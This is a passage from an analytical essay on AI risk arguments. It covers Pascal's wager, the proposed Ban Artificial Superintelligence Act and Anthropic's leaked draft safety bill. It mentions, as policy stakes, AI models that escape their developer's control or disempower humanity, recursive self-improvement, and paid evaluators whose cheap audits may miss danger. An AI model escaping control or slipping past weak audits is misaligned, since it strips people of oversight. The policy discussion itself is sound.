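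The test of alternative effects weakens this argument if "countless" means millions. A superintelligent system might also save millions, for example by finding cures for common diseases, and it is not obvious which result is more plausible. If Casar means everyone, cures do not offset the danger, because humanity could still find them later but could not recover from extinction. Delay would also do irreversible harm, since some patients would die before the cures arrived. But the argument is much stronger as a warning about extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, than about many deaths.

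The test of alternative causes affects the two halves of Casar's warning differently. The wrong humans could already kill enormous numbers of people with nuclear weapons, so Casar has to show that superintelligence would make that danger worse. A rogue superintelligence is a more specific danger, because it can happen only if someone builds one. But if the United States held back and another country went ahead, the danger would remain. The warning therefore supports a worldwide ban better than an American one, and the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

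Townhall opposes the ban partly because AI could "advance medicine". But knowledge that helps to design a drug may also help to design a virus, and the sponsors' press release says that AI models can already create viruses never seen before. Preventing a severe pandemic is at least as urgent as most medical advances, so the mere possibility of better medicine does not pass the test of alternative effects.

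The medical argument also does badly on the test of alternative causes. Medicine was advancing long before AI, and specialised programs might find the same cures without outperforming people at most other things. Anyone making the argument would have to explain why the cures require superintelligence, as they would for removing salt from seawater. The argument works better against the temporary pause that the bill would also impose, because a pause could affect models that medical researchers might use soon.

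Supporters and opponents of advanced AI could both strengthen their arguments with evidence of how likely the benefit or harm is, rather than only showing that it is possible. In a dialogue that Hansson invents, a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill replies that newspapers print the same claim about eggs and milk. The other speaker answers that about half of smokers die early because of smoking.

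### Pascal's wager and its reverse

Some critics say that preparing for dangers from AI that may never exist is a form of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that even people who doubt God's existence should bet on it, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. An infinite loss would reduce the threshold in the formula above to zero, so anyone who could describe a terrible enough machine could demand any sacrifice to prevent it.

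A common reply to Pascal's wager is that a different god might punish people who bet on Pascal's. This reply is essentially Hansson's test of alternative effects, and it works equally well against an argument that relies only on the size of the imagined disaster.

The objection that preparing for advanced AI is a Pascal's wager is weaker when there is evidence for a probability that people would act on elsewhere. Fewer than one house in a hundred catches fire in a given year, yet people don't usually call fire insurance a Pascal's wager. People who favour preparing add that those who refuse to act until disaster is certain make Pascal's mistake in reverse, because they treat any chance of safety, however small, as enough reason to do nothing, just as Pascal treated any chance of salvation as enough reason to bet.

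This is a good answer to a demand for certainty, but not to someone who thinks the danger is too improbable to justify a particular measure. The case for a measure depends on the chance that it prevents a disaster, which is smaller than the chance of AGI. Suppose AGI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in the relevant period, a 1 in 10 chance of causing a disaster if it arrives, and the measure has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing that disaster. The measure then has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a disaster. If the chance of AGI were 50 percent, this would rise to 1 in 200.

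Bouchard's forecast is lower than the 1 in 1,000 in this example, while the AI Futures Project's forecasts are closer to the 50 percent. Whether preparation looks like Pascal's wager therefore depends largely on which forecast one accepts, and the wager gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Two proposals that went to members of Congress in the autumn of 2026 take opposite positions on who should bear the burden of uncertainty. In September, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Developers could not build it, whatever evidence of safety they had, unless Congress changed the law.

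The sponsors have described the prohibited systems in different ways. A one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI. The press release mentions systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, but not systems that match them. Both documents also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

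The bill would treat less advanced systems more like drugs. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill would pause work on systems whose training takes more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running. Companies would then need the government's authorization to develop such models and its approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

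Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told its sponsors that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Uribe concludes from this possibility that nobody should play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Scholz's claim needs far more evidence than Uribe's because it is about what is likely, not just what is possible, but a ban could be justified even if Scholz is wrong.

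Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill seems to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Drug licensing does much the same, and nobody could wait for the harm if the harm was extinction. Reason's objection to the bill's scope is stronger. The bill prohibits any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. The bill would write Hansson's argument form, "A can lead to B", into criminal law, and it should define A more narrowly.

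The bill was still in committee in November. On 2 December Sanders said in the Senate that AI was a national emergency. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto it. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thinks it might win some Republican votes.

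### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would leave a model in use unless the government could persuade a court to stop it. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control would cause more than a billion dollars in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

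Nobody could show that a system that did not yet exist posed an imminent risk, so a company could start building one without first proving it was safe. The government could still intervene before public release, because the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who examine the models. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. This is like counting the price of the backup controls in the expected-loss example but not the damage they might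 prevent. A sensible judge who had just heard the evidence of risk would probably consider that harm anyway.

The evaluators are a further weakness. Developers could pay them, though not on condition of a favourable result, and evaluators could certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, they would be unlikely to detect a danger. A report of no danger would then be weak evidence that there was none, but the model would stay in use because of it.

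Bullock nevertheless called the draft "pretty reasonable", and more than other leading AI companies had offered. He considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. But Bullock adds that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he disliked, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic has some reason to worry about such use. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

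Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft bill by comparing it to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He said that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is open to abuse, but not a standard so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with the most advanced AI could be permanent. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

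Given the same evidence, Mowshowitz's rule is easier to justify than a permanent ban. A wrongful suspension of a few weeks does much less harm than a wrongful ban, so a lower probability of disaster is enough to warrant it. The rule would also address part of Bullock's concern if the company could get a quick hearing, though a hostile government could do a lot of damage with repeated short suspensions.

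Other critics think the draft goes too far. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) reports that former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the draft's lower threshold for counting a model as advanced could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. On 18 October, Cimino promised to revise the wording that would override some state laws, reconsider the risk thresholds and clarify how the government could block a model. As of 22 October, Anthropic had not presented a final version.
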